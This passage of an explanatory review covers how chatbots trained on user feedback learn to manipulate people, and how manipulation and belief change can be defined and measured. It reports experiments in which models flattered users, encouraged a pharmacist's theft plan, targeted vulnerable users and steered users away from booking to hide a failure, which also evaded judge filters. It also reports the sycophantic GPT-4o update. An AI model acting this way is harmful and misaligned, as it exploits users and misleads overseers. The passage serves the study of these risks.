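Another language model wrote about 128,000 different openings for these conversations. Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. To simulate feedback, they prompted a language model to take the user's point of view and rate each reply from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the rating model gave to each. In every round, the top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training made the thumbs-up conversations more likely and the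 thumbs-down ones less likely, and the updated model then produced the conversations for the next round.

The starting model rarely behaved harmfully except in some action-advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit asked whether she could take medication from work and sell it to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. When a flight booking failed, a model might ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful under the same training, so the effect isn't limited to one small model.

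Some of the results depend on generous assumptions. In action-advice, the simulated user who commits the harmful act has a good experience and may rate the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, and that most people in a therapy-like conversation would probably not reward encouragement to relapse. The second point led them to the next experiment.

### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

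Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users, whose profiles described them as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, rated encouragement highly, while users described as independent did not. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits and gave the other users appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening at smaller fractions of gameable users.

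A calculation with invented numbers shows why a large majority of sensible users offers so little protection. Suppose that encouragement earns 2 points more than good advice from a gameable user and 5 points less from anyone else. If 2% of users are gameable, encouraging everyone lowers the average score by 4.86 points, while encouraging only the gameable users raises it by 0.04. This small gain stays above zero however rare gameable users are, provided the model can recognise them. If it has to guess, encouragement raises the expected score only when the chance that the user is gameable exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

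The model easily learned to recognise gameable users. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of gameable and other users, Williams and colleagues replaced the descriptions of gullibility with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had at first made it behave more cautiously. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

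The system had acquired a usable model of humans without anybody writing one down. The colour test shows that a correlation between a visible trait and high ratings is enough for such a model, even without any concept of a weakness.

### Safety training and model judges

Two remedies did not reliably solve the problem. Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety data into every round, up to 75% of the training examples. This barely reduced the harm in therapy-talk, though it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem, since a model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse on them than the original. They measure, for instance, whether a model changes a quiz answer when the user suggests another, or praises a poem more because the user wrote it.

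The second remedy was a judge, a separate language model that removed harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried a general instruction, a longer set of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Judges often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking-assistance setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. The judge's input showed that the booking had failed, and its instructions explicitly described hiding an error as deception.

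The filters failed in two ways. In therapy-talk and political-questions, judges caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that remained. In booking-assistance and action-advice, the judges missed much of the subtle steering. The second failure is more worrying for a definition of manipulation, because a judge has to apply some definition, and a reply that raises a reasonable-sounding doubt about the weather gives the judge little to object to.

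Williams and colleagues also gave one model a hidden scratchpad and asked it to explain its motives. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, it wrote that it needed to validate a drug user's beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy. This looks like intent to manipulate, but the prompt strongly encouraged the model to give deep motives, and Williams and colleagues caution that such written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

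### Exploiting a user without changing them

These experiments are evidence of an incentive to exploit users, and weaker evidence of an incentive to change them. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changed preferences.

The distinction matters for the recommender definitions. Kasirzadeh and Evans identify exploited user tampering by comparing a system with one that learned in a world where its outputs had no effect on preferences. In therapy-talk, both systems would learn the same thing, because the conversation ends after one reply and gameable users already reward encouragement. The comparison would therefore find no exploited user tampering, even though the trained model tells an addict to relapse. A definition based on bounded rationality would classify this advice as manipulation, provided that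 rewarding it counts as an error. Action-advice is the only case where a reply clearly changes what the user does and the result raises later ratings.

The experiments also did not show what happens when a model has more time to influence a user. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

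The feedback also came from language models, and in three of the four settings the rating model was the same Llama model that training started from. Some of what the chatbot learned may therefore exploit the quirks of language models rather than those of people. Williams and colleagues respond that their result requires only a small minority of real users to reward harmful replies. They also cite a concurrent study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. The stakes in that study were lower, though, and there were no vulnerable users to single out.

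### Evidence from deployed chatbots

In the simulations, user ratings were normally the only reward. Companies combine them with other signals, which may or may not limit the incentive. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users in a small trial had liked the model, and the company released it although some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

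This is the best-known sign that the incentive operates outside simulations, but it isn't a controlled test. OpenAI made several changes at once, and it calls its account an early assessment. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted earlier the same week, OpenAI attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That remedy carries a risk known from recommender systems. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms adopted long-term measures partly to reduce clickbait, but that longer horizons give a system more opportunity to change people gradually.

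Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, isolated the effect of user feedback in Meta's general chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart, a reaction that users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for hearts, and tested them on live users.

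| Weight on hearts | Change in the rate of hearts |
|---|---|
| 0 | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly. Its scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and Han and colleagues found that the heart model sometimes penalised justified refusals. Giving hearts too much weight also made the chatbot repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often give a heart when they end a conversation, so a farewell can raise the predicted score without pleasing the user.

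Nie and colleagues found a similar bias in thumbs-up data, which tend to come at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They used predicted user reactions only to help select example replies, not to train the chatbot directly. The twelfth version of their chatbot shows another way such training goes wrong. It scored higher than its predecessor on a reward model 70.7% of the time on user conversations, but use fell by 2.9% in a live test. The chatbot had exploited an error in the company's model of its users, not an error made by the users.

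Other versions did increase engagement, by up to 8.8% for regularity of use and 19.4% for amount of use. These figures show that training can change what users do. They don't distinguish a chatbot that people enjoy more from one that exploits a weakness, and they don't measure whether users' beliefs changed.

### Manipulation by imitation

A model can also manipulate users without an incentive to change them. Novels, advertisements and online arguments often use guilt, flattery and false urgency, and a model learns to continue such text during pre-training, when no user affects its score. Carroll and colleagues add that such text is hard to filter out because manipulation can be subtle.

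Imitation continues after pre-training. Nie and colleagues wanted their chatbots to use fewer emojis, so they removed every emoji from replies before the reward model scored them. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. They attribute the rise to the chatbots copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. The reward model could have favoured a cheerful tone that tends to come with emojis, so the test doesn't rule out every indirect reward. Emoji use is also a matter of style and isn't manipulation in itself. But the result is a reason not to assume that any behaviour that increases during reward training must have been rewarded.

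Imitation and incentive probably work together. The training method in Williams and colleagues' experiments found better-rewarded replies only by randomly sampling what the model already produced, so a harmful reply had to occur occasionally before high ratings could make it common. The model would have learned to produce such replies by imitating text in pre-training.

Definitions of manipulation that require an incentive exclude cases where a model manipulates by imitation. A shopping assistant might write "only two left" because thousands of sales pages do. The shopper hurries and makes the same mistake whether or not training rewarded sales. Under these definitions, the sentence would be manipulative from an assistant rewarded for sales but not from one that wasn't, though the shopper can't see how either was trained. The bounded-rationality definition has the same problem as long as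 it requires the system to gain from the error.

One solution is to broaden the definition of an incentive. In their 2024 work on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues count an objective as an incentive for influence even if it leads to influence only as a side effect of successful optimisation. Applied to pre-training, this broader definition would cover imitation, since a perfect imitator of manipulative text would sometimes manipulate. But "incentive" would then no longer mean that the system benefits from the change in the person.

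The alternative is to define manipulation by how a reply affects the person's reasoning and to treat incentives as one of its causes. In their 2023 review, Carroll and colleagues find that incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, but expect them to account for a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice. On this approach, a developer who removes user ratings from the reward has removed a cause of manipulation but still has to check the replies for it.

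## What is an action when a system can say anything?

To check a reply for manipulation, a developer usually has to compare it with other replies the system could have given. The definitions for recommender systems rely on similar comparisons. In work on systems that choose from short lists, Kasirzadeh and Evans compare a recommendation with the one a system would make if it couldn't affect preferences, and Farquhar and colleagues compare each action with a default.

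A language model builds a reply from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks each one from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 100-token replies is:

50,000^100 = 5^100 × 10^400 ≈ 10^470

Most of these replies are gibberish, but leaving it out doesn't help much. If only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would still be 10^100 replies.

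Researchers can model dialogue as a decision process despite the very large number of possible replies. *Context-Aware Language Modeling for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Snell, Yang and colleagues, 2022) does this for a flight-booking assistant. The state is the conversation so far, the table of flights, and the flight the customer wants, which the assistant can't see. Each complete reply is an action, and the reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Training is possible because it needs examples of good replies, not a list of all replies. However, applying a definition that compares actions requires knowing what effects the other possible replies would have had.

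### One answer in three wordings

Suppose a shopping assistant earns £10 for every extended warranty it sells, and a user asks whether to buy one for a laptop. The three replies below give the same facts. The sales figures are invented.

| Wording | Reply | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | About one in ten of these laptops needs a repair in its third year. A repair costs £300, and the warranty costs £60. | 30% |
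| Reassuring | About nine in ten of these laptops get through their third year without a repair. A repair costs £300, and the warranty costs £60. | 20% |
| Protective | For £60, you can protect yourself from the £300 repair bill that about one in ten owners of these laptops faces in the third year. | 50% |

Repairs cost the average owner £30, so the warranty is a poor buy for anyone who could afford a £300 bill. The formula that Wu and colleagues took from prospect theory can't explain the difference in sales, because its only inputs are probabilities and amounts, which are the same in all three replies. A human model for conversation also needs the wording as an input.

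### Intent and the missing list of alternatives

An obvious question is whether the assistant chose the protective wording in order to sell the warranty. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a precise test. On their definition, an agent intends an action if it had an alternative and, by its own beliefs, no alternative had higher expected utility. It intends to affect an outcome by doing *a* if the outcome belongs to a smallest set of outcomes, O, for which:

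expected utility of a ≤ expected utility of the best alternative, with O fixed as a would have left it

In other words, once the agent has those outcomes anyway, it has no further reason to prefer *a*. The modeller chooses the reference set of alternatives, and this choice can change which outcomes count as intended. In one of the paper's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is having no job, but he intends only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is another job that pays the same and pleases his parents.

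The same thing happens with the warranty. The protective wording earns the assistant £5 on average, which is half of £10.

| Reference set | Best alternative earns | Does the assistant intend to affect the sale? |
|---|---|---|
| The plain wording | £3 | Yes |
| The plain and reassuring wordings | £3 | Yes |
| The protective wording with one synonym changed | £5 | No |
| A pushier reply that sells to 60% of users | £6 | No |

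When the plain wording is the only alternative, fixing the sale makes the two replies equally good, so the sale was the assistant's reason for choosing the protective one. Adding the synonym as an alternative removes this result because the assistant then has an equally good option before anyone fixes an outcome. The smallest set O is therefore empty, and the assistant intends to affect nothing. Ties like this may be rare in a short list of actions, but almost every sentence has a paraphrase that works as well.

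Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller restrict the reference set partly because the full set can be too large to compute with. They suggest a natural default, such as doing nothing, or the action society would regard as moral. They accept that people may disagree about the right model. In a conversation, silence is an odd default after a direct question, and there are many honest answers to choose from.

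Without such a restriction, the test is impossible to run. The time needed to check whether an agent intended an action grows as a polynomial in the number of actions, which computer scientists normally consider manageable. But a computer checking a billion replies per second would need about 10^461 seconds to check 10^470 of them. Each check would also require the system's own estimate of what the reply would achieve. In their 2023 review, Carroll and colleagues note that such definitions are hard to apply without the agent's utility function and world model, and that a language model's world model is often implicit and hard to access.

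Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, bases a definition of direct intent on criminal law. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe the result, could foresee that its action might cause the result, and aimed at it. The aim can be explicit or implicit, and an implicit aim requires only that the agent foresaw an alternative less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this condition by saying that courts reason this way. Someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head had less dangerous options, so a court infers that they meant to harm.

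When thousands of phrasings are available, this inference attributes too many aims to the assistant. Suppose the assistant gives the plain reply and can foresee the sales figures in the table. The reassuring wording was less likely to produce a sale, so the assistant implicitly aimed at a sale. The protective wording was less likely to produce a refusal, so it also implicitly aimed at a refusal. A system that can say anything nearly always has both a milder and a stronger reply available, so Ashton's implicit aim attributes intent to it in almost every case, whereas Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition attributes almost no intent when applied to the same full set of replies.

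An explicit aim would settle the matter, but someone would have to establish what the system aims at. Ashton observes that algorithms trained by model-free reinforcement learning, which learn what actions lead to reward without modeling the world, might not explicitly predict the results of their actions. One advantage of his definition for conversation is that an agent can intend an unlikely result. An assistant could therefore intend a sale even if its wording raised the chance of one by only a percentage point or two.

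### Kenton's definition for language agents

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, proposed a definition of manipulation for systems that act only by producing text. It doesn't require intent. Communication from such a system is manipulative if it meets these conditions:

1. The human registers something from the system.
2. The human responds in a way that
   - (a) benefits the system, and
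   - (b) results from bypassed rational deliberation, a faulty mental state, or pressure, meaning that the system imposes a cost if the human doesn't comply.

Condition 1 is easy to meet. Condition 2(a) separates manipulation from error. Kenton and colleagues think it can be applied to machines because developers often know the objective. Carroll and colleagues reply that the objective is often not enough and one has to examine the whole training setup, including the data.

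Condition 2(b) joins three philosophical accounts of manipulation because none of them covers every case. An account based on trickery covers gaslighting, which makes someone doubt their own judgment, but not charm or peer pressure. An account based on pressure covers a chatbot that threatens to stop talking to the user, but not some kinds of trickery. The third account is based on bypassing deliberation, but Kenton and colleagues concede that nobody has made clear what counts as doing so.

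They admit that the combined definition is broad. It can include graphic pictures of the harm from smoking, stories that play on the emotions, and jokes that work by briefly creating a false belief. They accept this because they would rather know about all such influence, even when it benefits the person. A definition this broad is reasonable for a safety team reviewing suspicious replies, but it would be a poor basis for banning them.

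The user reads the protective wording, and the sale earns the assistant money, but whether the user's worry about a £300 bill is a faulty mental state depends on how worried a person should be about a 10% risk, which the definition does not specify. A bounded-rationality definition can supply a standard, for example that the worry is faulty if the user gives the risk more weight than its probability justifies. The words "results from" also require the comparison with alternatives again, because they imply that the user would have responded differently without the faulty state.

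### Changing a belief without asserting it

The protective reply never states that the warranty is good value, though many readers would take it to mean that. Linguists call a belief that an utterance suggests without stating it an implicature. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, define it in terms of common ground, the set of beliefs that people in a conversation mutually hold. A function G gives the probability that a belief b is part of the common ground, given the context c and what people have said so far. An utterance u implicates b if:

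G(b | c, u) > G(not b | c, u)

A later utterance v cancels the implicature if:

G(b | c, u, v) < G(b | c, u)

Suppose that after the protective reply, G assigns a 65% probability to the belief that the warranty is good value. Since 65% is more than 35%, the reply implicates that belief. If the assistant then adds that most buyers never make a claim and the probability falls to 30%, the assistant has cancelled the implicature. It has made no false statement at either point.

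Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues give the example of a remark that "some" places charge a tax, which suggests that not all of them do. The usual explanation is that a speaker who meant "all" could have said "all". Listeners therefore compare an utterance with alternatives, but only a few obvious ones. A definition of intent could similarly restrict its reference set to replies that the listener might have expected, although expectations differ between listeners.

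The formula for implicature does not fully measure influence, because it compares b with its negation only after the utterance. If the user gave the warranty a 65% chance of being good value both before and after the reply, the formula would still count the reply as implicating this. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues found a related problem when they tested language models on 271 examples. The models often picked the implied belief without seeing the context or the utterance, perhaps because it was plausible anyway. Common ground also leaves out private reactions, such as a user's worry about the repair bill, which can affect the purchase even if the user and assistant don't both take it for granted.

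These results also matter for automated checks, because a model that judges replies for manipulation could miss what they imply. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people at recognising some kinds of implicature, including the "some" and "all" kind, but models struggled to do better than chance on implicatures from real conversations.

### Why the effect of a framing is hard to isolate

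A researcher could show the plain reply to one randomly chosen group and the protective reply to another. The difference in sales would be a fair estimate of the effect of showing one reply instead of the other, but not of the effect of protective framing, because the replies also differ in other ways. The protective reply opens with the price, addresses the reader as "you", uses the word "bill" and has one sentence instead of two.

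Statisticians study this problem under the name "text as a treatment", by analogy with a drug in a medical trial. *Text-Transport* (2023) gives the example of optimism, which tends to occur with positive emotion, so the *natural effect* of optimism in a text includes part of the effect of positive emotion. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) defines the *isolated effect* as the effect of one feature when the rest of the text has the same distribution with and without it. Measuring this effect for the warranty would require protective and non-protective replies with the same mix of openings, lengths and forms of address. Some combinations of features may hardly exist, since it is difficult to offer readers protection without mentioning a threat.

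The feature a researcher labels may also differ from the one readers perceive. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) separates the effect of a label from the effect of the perceived feature, because changing the label may also change other things in the text. Telling a model to "write protectively", for example, changes everything the model associates with that instruction.

In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) tried to produce texts that differ mainly in one feature by strengthening that feature inside a language model as it writes. They concede that this is rarely precise and probably changes related features too. The usual remedy is to adjust for the remaining differences with an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a text's content and style. But a detailed embedding also encodes whether the text has the feature under study,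 so texts with matching embeddings either all have the feature or all lack it, and comparing them can't show its effect. A cruder embedding allows the comparison but misses some of the other differences.

Feldman and colleagues remove the information about the feature from the embedding before making the adjustment. This clearly improved results in partly synthetic simulations where they knew the true effect. However, a researcher still has to choose the feature first. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) describes this as typical of the field and proposes searching over learned features instead. Such a search might find a persuasive framing that nobody had named, but it would not show whether the framing works through an error in reasoning.

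### Tokens, replies, strategies and policies

Some of these difficulties come from treating the whole reply as the action. A developer could instead treat each token as an action, because it is possible to list all 50,000 options at each step and sample how the model would continue after each. But the plain and reassuring replies first differ at "one" and "nine", and neither word is manipulative on its own. The framing appears only when the sentence is complete, so comparing tokens misses the meaning that affects the reader.

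Treating each complete reply as an action keeps that meaning, and replies are what a user would complain about. But there are too many possible replies to list, and judging them one at a time misses tactics that develop over several turns, such as agreeing with the user's goal before recasting the decision. A single reply also isn't enough to tell whether the system chose its wording for its effect or by chance.

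Grouping replies into rhetorical strategies, such as reassuring the user or stressing a loss, produces a short list of actions and solves the synonym problem, because paraphrases that use the same strategy count as one action. Snell and colleagues describe older dialogue systems that chose among hand-designed abstract actions and used a separate component to put the choice into words. Their own system trains partly on an abstract action, which flight to suggest. This works for booking because success depends on the flight and not on the phrasing. A similar scheme for the warranty might put all three replies in one category, "give the repair odds and the price", and lose the differences in framing. The categories have to preserve those differences, and any strategy missing from the list goes unnoticed.

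The largest unit is the policy, which covers all of the system's conversations. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a video recommender that earns 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, but also watches anything addictive. A "helpful" policy shows what the user prefers, and a "manipulative" policy always shows addictive content. Both earn 1 every time, so the reward doesn't distinguish them. With a user who isn't tempted by addictive content, the helpful policy still earns 1 but the manipulative one earns 0. This comparison requires only two policies and two kinds of user, not a list of alternative videos.

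Ward and colleagues also define intent by how an agent would adapt to such changes. An agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. They can infer intent from behaviour alone if the agent is robustly optimal and adapts only to gain utility, but that is not a safe assumption for a language model.

### What a definition over policies costs

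Defining manipulation over policies or strategies is the best way to handle the number of possible replies, because a researcher can sample conversations without listing what else the system might have written. If 30% of users buy the warranty in a sample of 1,000 conversations, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, whether the system could have written a hundred replies or 10^470. The researcher also doesn't have to isolate the framing, because the whole policy is the treatment.

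However, averages can hide harm to a minority. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to single out vulnerable users even when they were only 2% of the total. If a policy raised the chance of a sale by 30 percentage points for such a group and had no effect on anyone else, the overall sales rate would rise by only 0.6 points. A researcher would need about 47,000 conversations with each policy for that difference to reach two standard errors. A researcher who knew which users were vulnerable could test them separately with far fewer conversations.

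The bigger problem is that a definition over policies cannot classify a single reply. One assistant might use the protective wording at random, and another might reserve it for anxious users. A user who bought the warranty would have read the same sentence and spent the same £60 in both cases, but only the second assistant's policy targets a weakness, so a transcript of the conversation could not settle a complaint. A judgment about the policy could also stop applying whenever the developer updated the model or the shop changed its instructions. A definition over strategies avoids part of this problem, since one reply can be evidence of a strategy, but it works only for strategies that someone has already identified.

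## How can a change of belief be measured?

A researcher who samples conversations to judge a policy has to record some outcome of each one. A warranty sale is easy to count, but most influence in conversation doesn't end in a purchase. In the recommender models, the outcome was a change in the user's tastes. For a system that argues and explains, the natural replacement is belief. Let b_t be how strongly a person believes a statement after the system's reply number t, on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. Then:

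belief shift = b after the conversation − b before it

Belief has an advantage over taste as a state variable because many beliefs are true or false, so researchers can sometimes check whether a conversation made a person's beliefs more accurate. They can measure beliefs by asking people directly, observing their behavior, or estimating their beliefs from the transcript.

### Ratings, confidence and probabilities

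Researchers usually measure a change of belief by having people rate their belief on a slider from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, did this with 1,035 people who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, in some cases while the model pursued a hidden aim. They chose a slider over a scale with a few fixed options because it registers small shifts and fewer people start at the very top or bottom, though someone who starts at 97 can still move up by only three points.

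A rating also depends on how people read the statement. One of Shen and colleagues' statements was "AI can provide emotional or mental health support". Someone might start at 40 because they take this to mean replacing a therapist, and end at 70 because the conversation made them think of comfort on a bad evening. Their rating has risen by 30 points, but their view of what AI can do may not have changed. The statement also affects how far a rating can rise or fall. Which statement people saw explained 23% of the variation in their starting ratings, so an average over statements mixes people whose ratings had a lot of room to move with people whose ratings had little.

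Shen and colleagues also asked people how confident they were, because confidence can change while a belief rating stays the same. A user might rate a statement at 70 before and after a conversation while their confidence goes from 30 to 90. The belief shift is zero, but the user will probably be harder to talk out of the belief later.

Asking for the probability of a definite event removes much of the vagueness. In the warranty example, a researcher could ask how likely the laptop is to need a repair in its third year, and the correct answer is 10%. The researcher can also pay people for accuracy. A common rule pays 1 − (q − x)², where q is the probability the person reports and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 30% expects to earn 0.79 by reporting 30% but only 0.75 by reporting 50%, and in general people maximize their expected payment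 by reporting what they believe. The rule can't be applied to a question such as whether a policy is fair, because no event settles the answer.

### Demand effects and regression to the mean

A demand effect occurs when participants guess what the experimenter hopes to find and answer accordingly. The guess is easy for someone who rates a policy on a slider, hears ten minutes of argument for it, and then sees the same slider again. Shen and colleagues put distractor questions at the start of the study to make its purpose less obvious. Afterwards they asked people to describe the conversation in their own words, so they could compare each description with the rating. This helps, but participants who want to please the experimenter can also slant their descriptions.

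Regression to the mean can produce an apparent shift in belief even when everyone answers honestly. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 debate people about statements such as "Social media are making people stupid." The model argued for the statement if the person's first rating was 50 or lower and against it otherwise. A shift counted as positive if it was toward the position the model argued for.

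Suppose everyone's settled view is 50, but people are equally likely to mark 40 or 60 on any occasion. The model argues for the statement to those who first mark 40 and against it to those who first mark 60. Each group's next ratings average 50, so both groups seem to have moved ten points in the direction the model argued, although it has persuaded nobody.

Moore and colleagues use a control group to account for regression to the mean. People in this group rated the same kind of statement twice but talked to the model about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Their ratings regress too, so comparing the groups removes that effect. Ratings shifted significantly more than in the control group whether people typed, spoke, or discussed a decision of their own. However, the published group sizes appear to leave only nine people in the control group, so its average is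 a rough estimate. The comparison also does less to rule out demand effects, because someone who has been chatting about pets has no reason to think the experimenter wants them to change their opinion of social media.

### Choices with money at stake

A choice with money at stake is harder to fake than a rating. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* covered public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their views and then faced two choices. After a policy conversation, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the United States) to a campaign group, which was fictitious but which participants had reason to think was real. In the finance task, they could stake an extra dollar on the investment strategy they had just chosen, believing that the stake might double or halve. In the health task, they could trade part of their bonus for a trial of a food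 supplement.

These choices don't measure a change of belief directly. The researchers always matched the petition and the campaign group to the participant's final rating, so a lifelong supporter of the policy would sign as readily as someone who had just come to support it. Only a comparison with people who never spoke to the model shows whether it had any influence. Some choices are also ambiguous. The researchers counted a request to see a financial adviser as commitment to the chosen strategy, but a person might make that request because they have doubts.

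Choices and ratings can also rank countries differently. In the policy and health tasks, participants in India were more likely than those in Britain and America to commit themselves by petition, consultation or payment, but fewer of them gave ratings that showed they had become more convinced of the view they already held.

### Following a belief through the conversation

Two ratings can't show when a belief changed, so Moore and colleagues asked for a new rating after each of the model's messages. They used an algorithm to sort 84 people into two groups by how their ratings changed over time. In one group of 44, the average shift by the end was 0.04, where 1 is the full range of the scale. In the other group of 40, it was 0.44, and much of the change came early and then partly reversed. The average over everyone is about 0.23, which is far from the average for either group. An algorithm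 of this kind returns as many groups as the researcher requests, so the split doesn't prove that there are two kinds of people, but it does show that an average can hide large differences between people.

Repeated questions have a cost, since each one reminds the participant which statement the study is about. A method that only reads the transcript avoids this. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, used linear probes, which are small classifiers that work on a language model's internal numbers. When a model reads a conversation, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, h. The probe computes:

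probabilities of "persuaded" and "not persuaded" = softmax(W × h + c)

Softmax turns any set of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts only the weights W and the constants c, not the language model. GPT-4o wrote roughly 100 training conversations of each kind, and a small Llama model processed them. The trained probe takes the first turn, then the first two, and so on, producing an estimate for each point in the conversation.

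Jaipersaud and colleagues tested the probe on conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity, using the actual decision to donate as the correct answer. The probe separated successes from failures best in the middle of the conversation and worst during greetings and goodbyes. In synthetic conversations, where the persuasion came late, it separated them perfectly at the second-to-last turn. Because most of the original conversations were successes, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write extra failures. The probe may therefore have picked up some differences between human and machine writing.

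The probe works from the words of a conversation, so it can score politeness as agreement. In one case, its estimate dropped sharply when a person firmly refused to donate, then rose again when the two wished each other a nice day. The probe also can't detect a change of mind that the person doesn't show. Its output is the probability that the attempt succeeded, so an estimate of 0.8 doesn't mean that the person now believes the statement at 80 out of 100.

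### Strengthening and flipping

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* turns its before-and-after ratings into two yes-or-no outcomes, and a person's first rating determines which one applies to them.

- **Belief strengthening** applies to people who start at exactly 50 or on the side the model argues for. It occurs if they move further in that direction.
- **Belief flip** applies to people who start on the opposite side. It occurs if they cross 50.

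The invented ratings below show how much this choice matters. Four people talk to system X, four others with the same starting views talk to system Y, and both systems argue for a policy.

| Rating before | After system X | After system Y |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48 | 21 |
| 45 | 46 | 52 |
| 60 | 61 | 75 |
| 80 | 81 | 80 |
| **Average shift** | **+7.75** | **+5.75** |
| **Strengthened** | **2 of 2** | **1 of 2** |
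| **Flipped** | **0 of 2** | **1 of 2** |

System X produces the larger average shift and does better on strengthening, but only system Y flips anyone. The largest movement in the table, from 20 to 48, counts as a failure to flip, while a move from 60 to 61 counts as successful strengthening. Regression to the mean also makes flips more common and strengthening less common, even without persuasion, because people who start on one side of 50 partly by chance tend to drift back towards it.

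The researchers therefore report both outcomes as odds ratios against a control group that read biased information cards. If 40% of people flip after talking to the model and 25% flip after reading the cards, the odds are 0.4/0.6 and 0.25/0.75, and the ratio is 2. The chance of a flip is only 60% higher, so an odds ratio of 2 doesn't mean that the chance has doubled.

The measures also gave different results in the real data. In the finance task, telling the model to use manipulative techniques significantly increased strengthening compared with only giving it a covert goal, but made no significant difference to flips. In the health task, a model with only the covert goal strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did, but the flip measure showed no such disadvantage.

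### Belief misalignment

None of these measures distinguishes a shift towards the truth from a shift away from it. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, propose a measure that does. They describe the relevant part of the world as a list of facts, φ, each of which is 1 if true and 0 if false. The listener's beliefs form a list of the same length. If the speaker makes n utterances:

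belief misalignment = (distance from φ after the last utterance − distance from φ before the first) / n

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences for each fact. Suppose a house has a garage, no garden and a basement, so φ = (1, 0, 1). A buyer starts undecided, at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and is at (0.2, 0.5, 0.5) after three utterances from the seller.

distance before = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5

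distance after = 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.8

belief misalignment = (1.8 − 1.5) / 3 = 0.1

A positive score means the buyer has moved away from the truth. If belief in the garage had risen to 0.8 instead, the score would have been −0.1.

The buyer could have reasoned correctly and still ended up at 0.2. Abdulhai and colleagues model a listener who assumes that each statement is probably true. If the seller denies that there is a garage and the buyer expects sellers to be right 80% of the time, then by the laws of probability the buyer's belief in the garage should fall from 0.5 to 0.2. Belief misalignment therefore measures how far someone has been misled, whether or not the speaker exploited an error in that person's reasoning.

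The formula compares only the buyer's beliefs at the start and the end, so if the seller misleads the buyer early and corrects them in the last sentence, the score is zero, even if the buyer paid a deposit in between. The formula also divides by the number of utterances, so the same false belief scores 0.05 instead of 0.1 if the seller takes six utterances to create it.

### Misleading truths and failed lies

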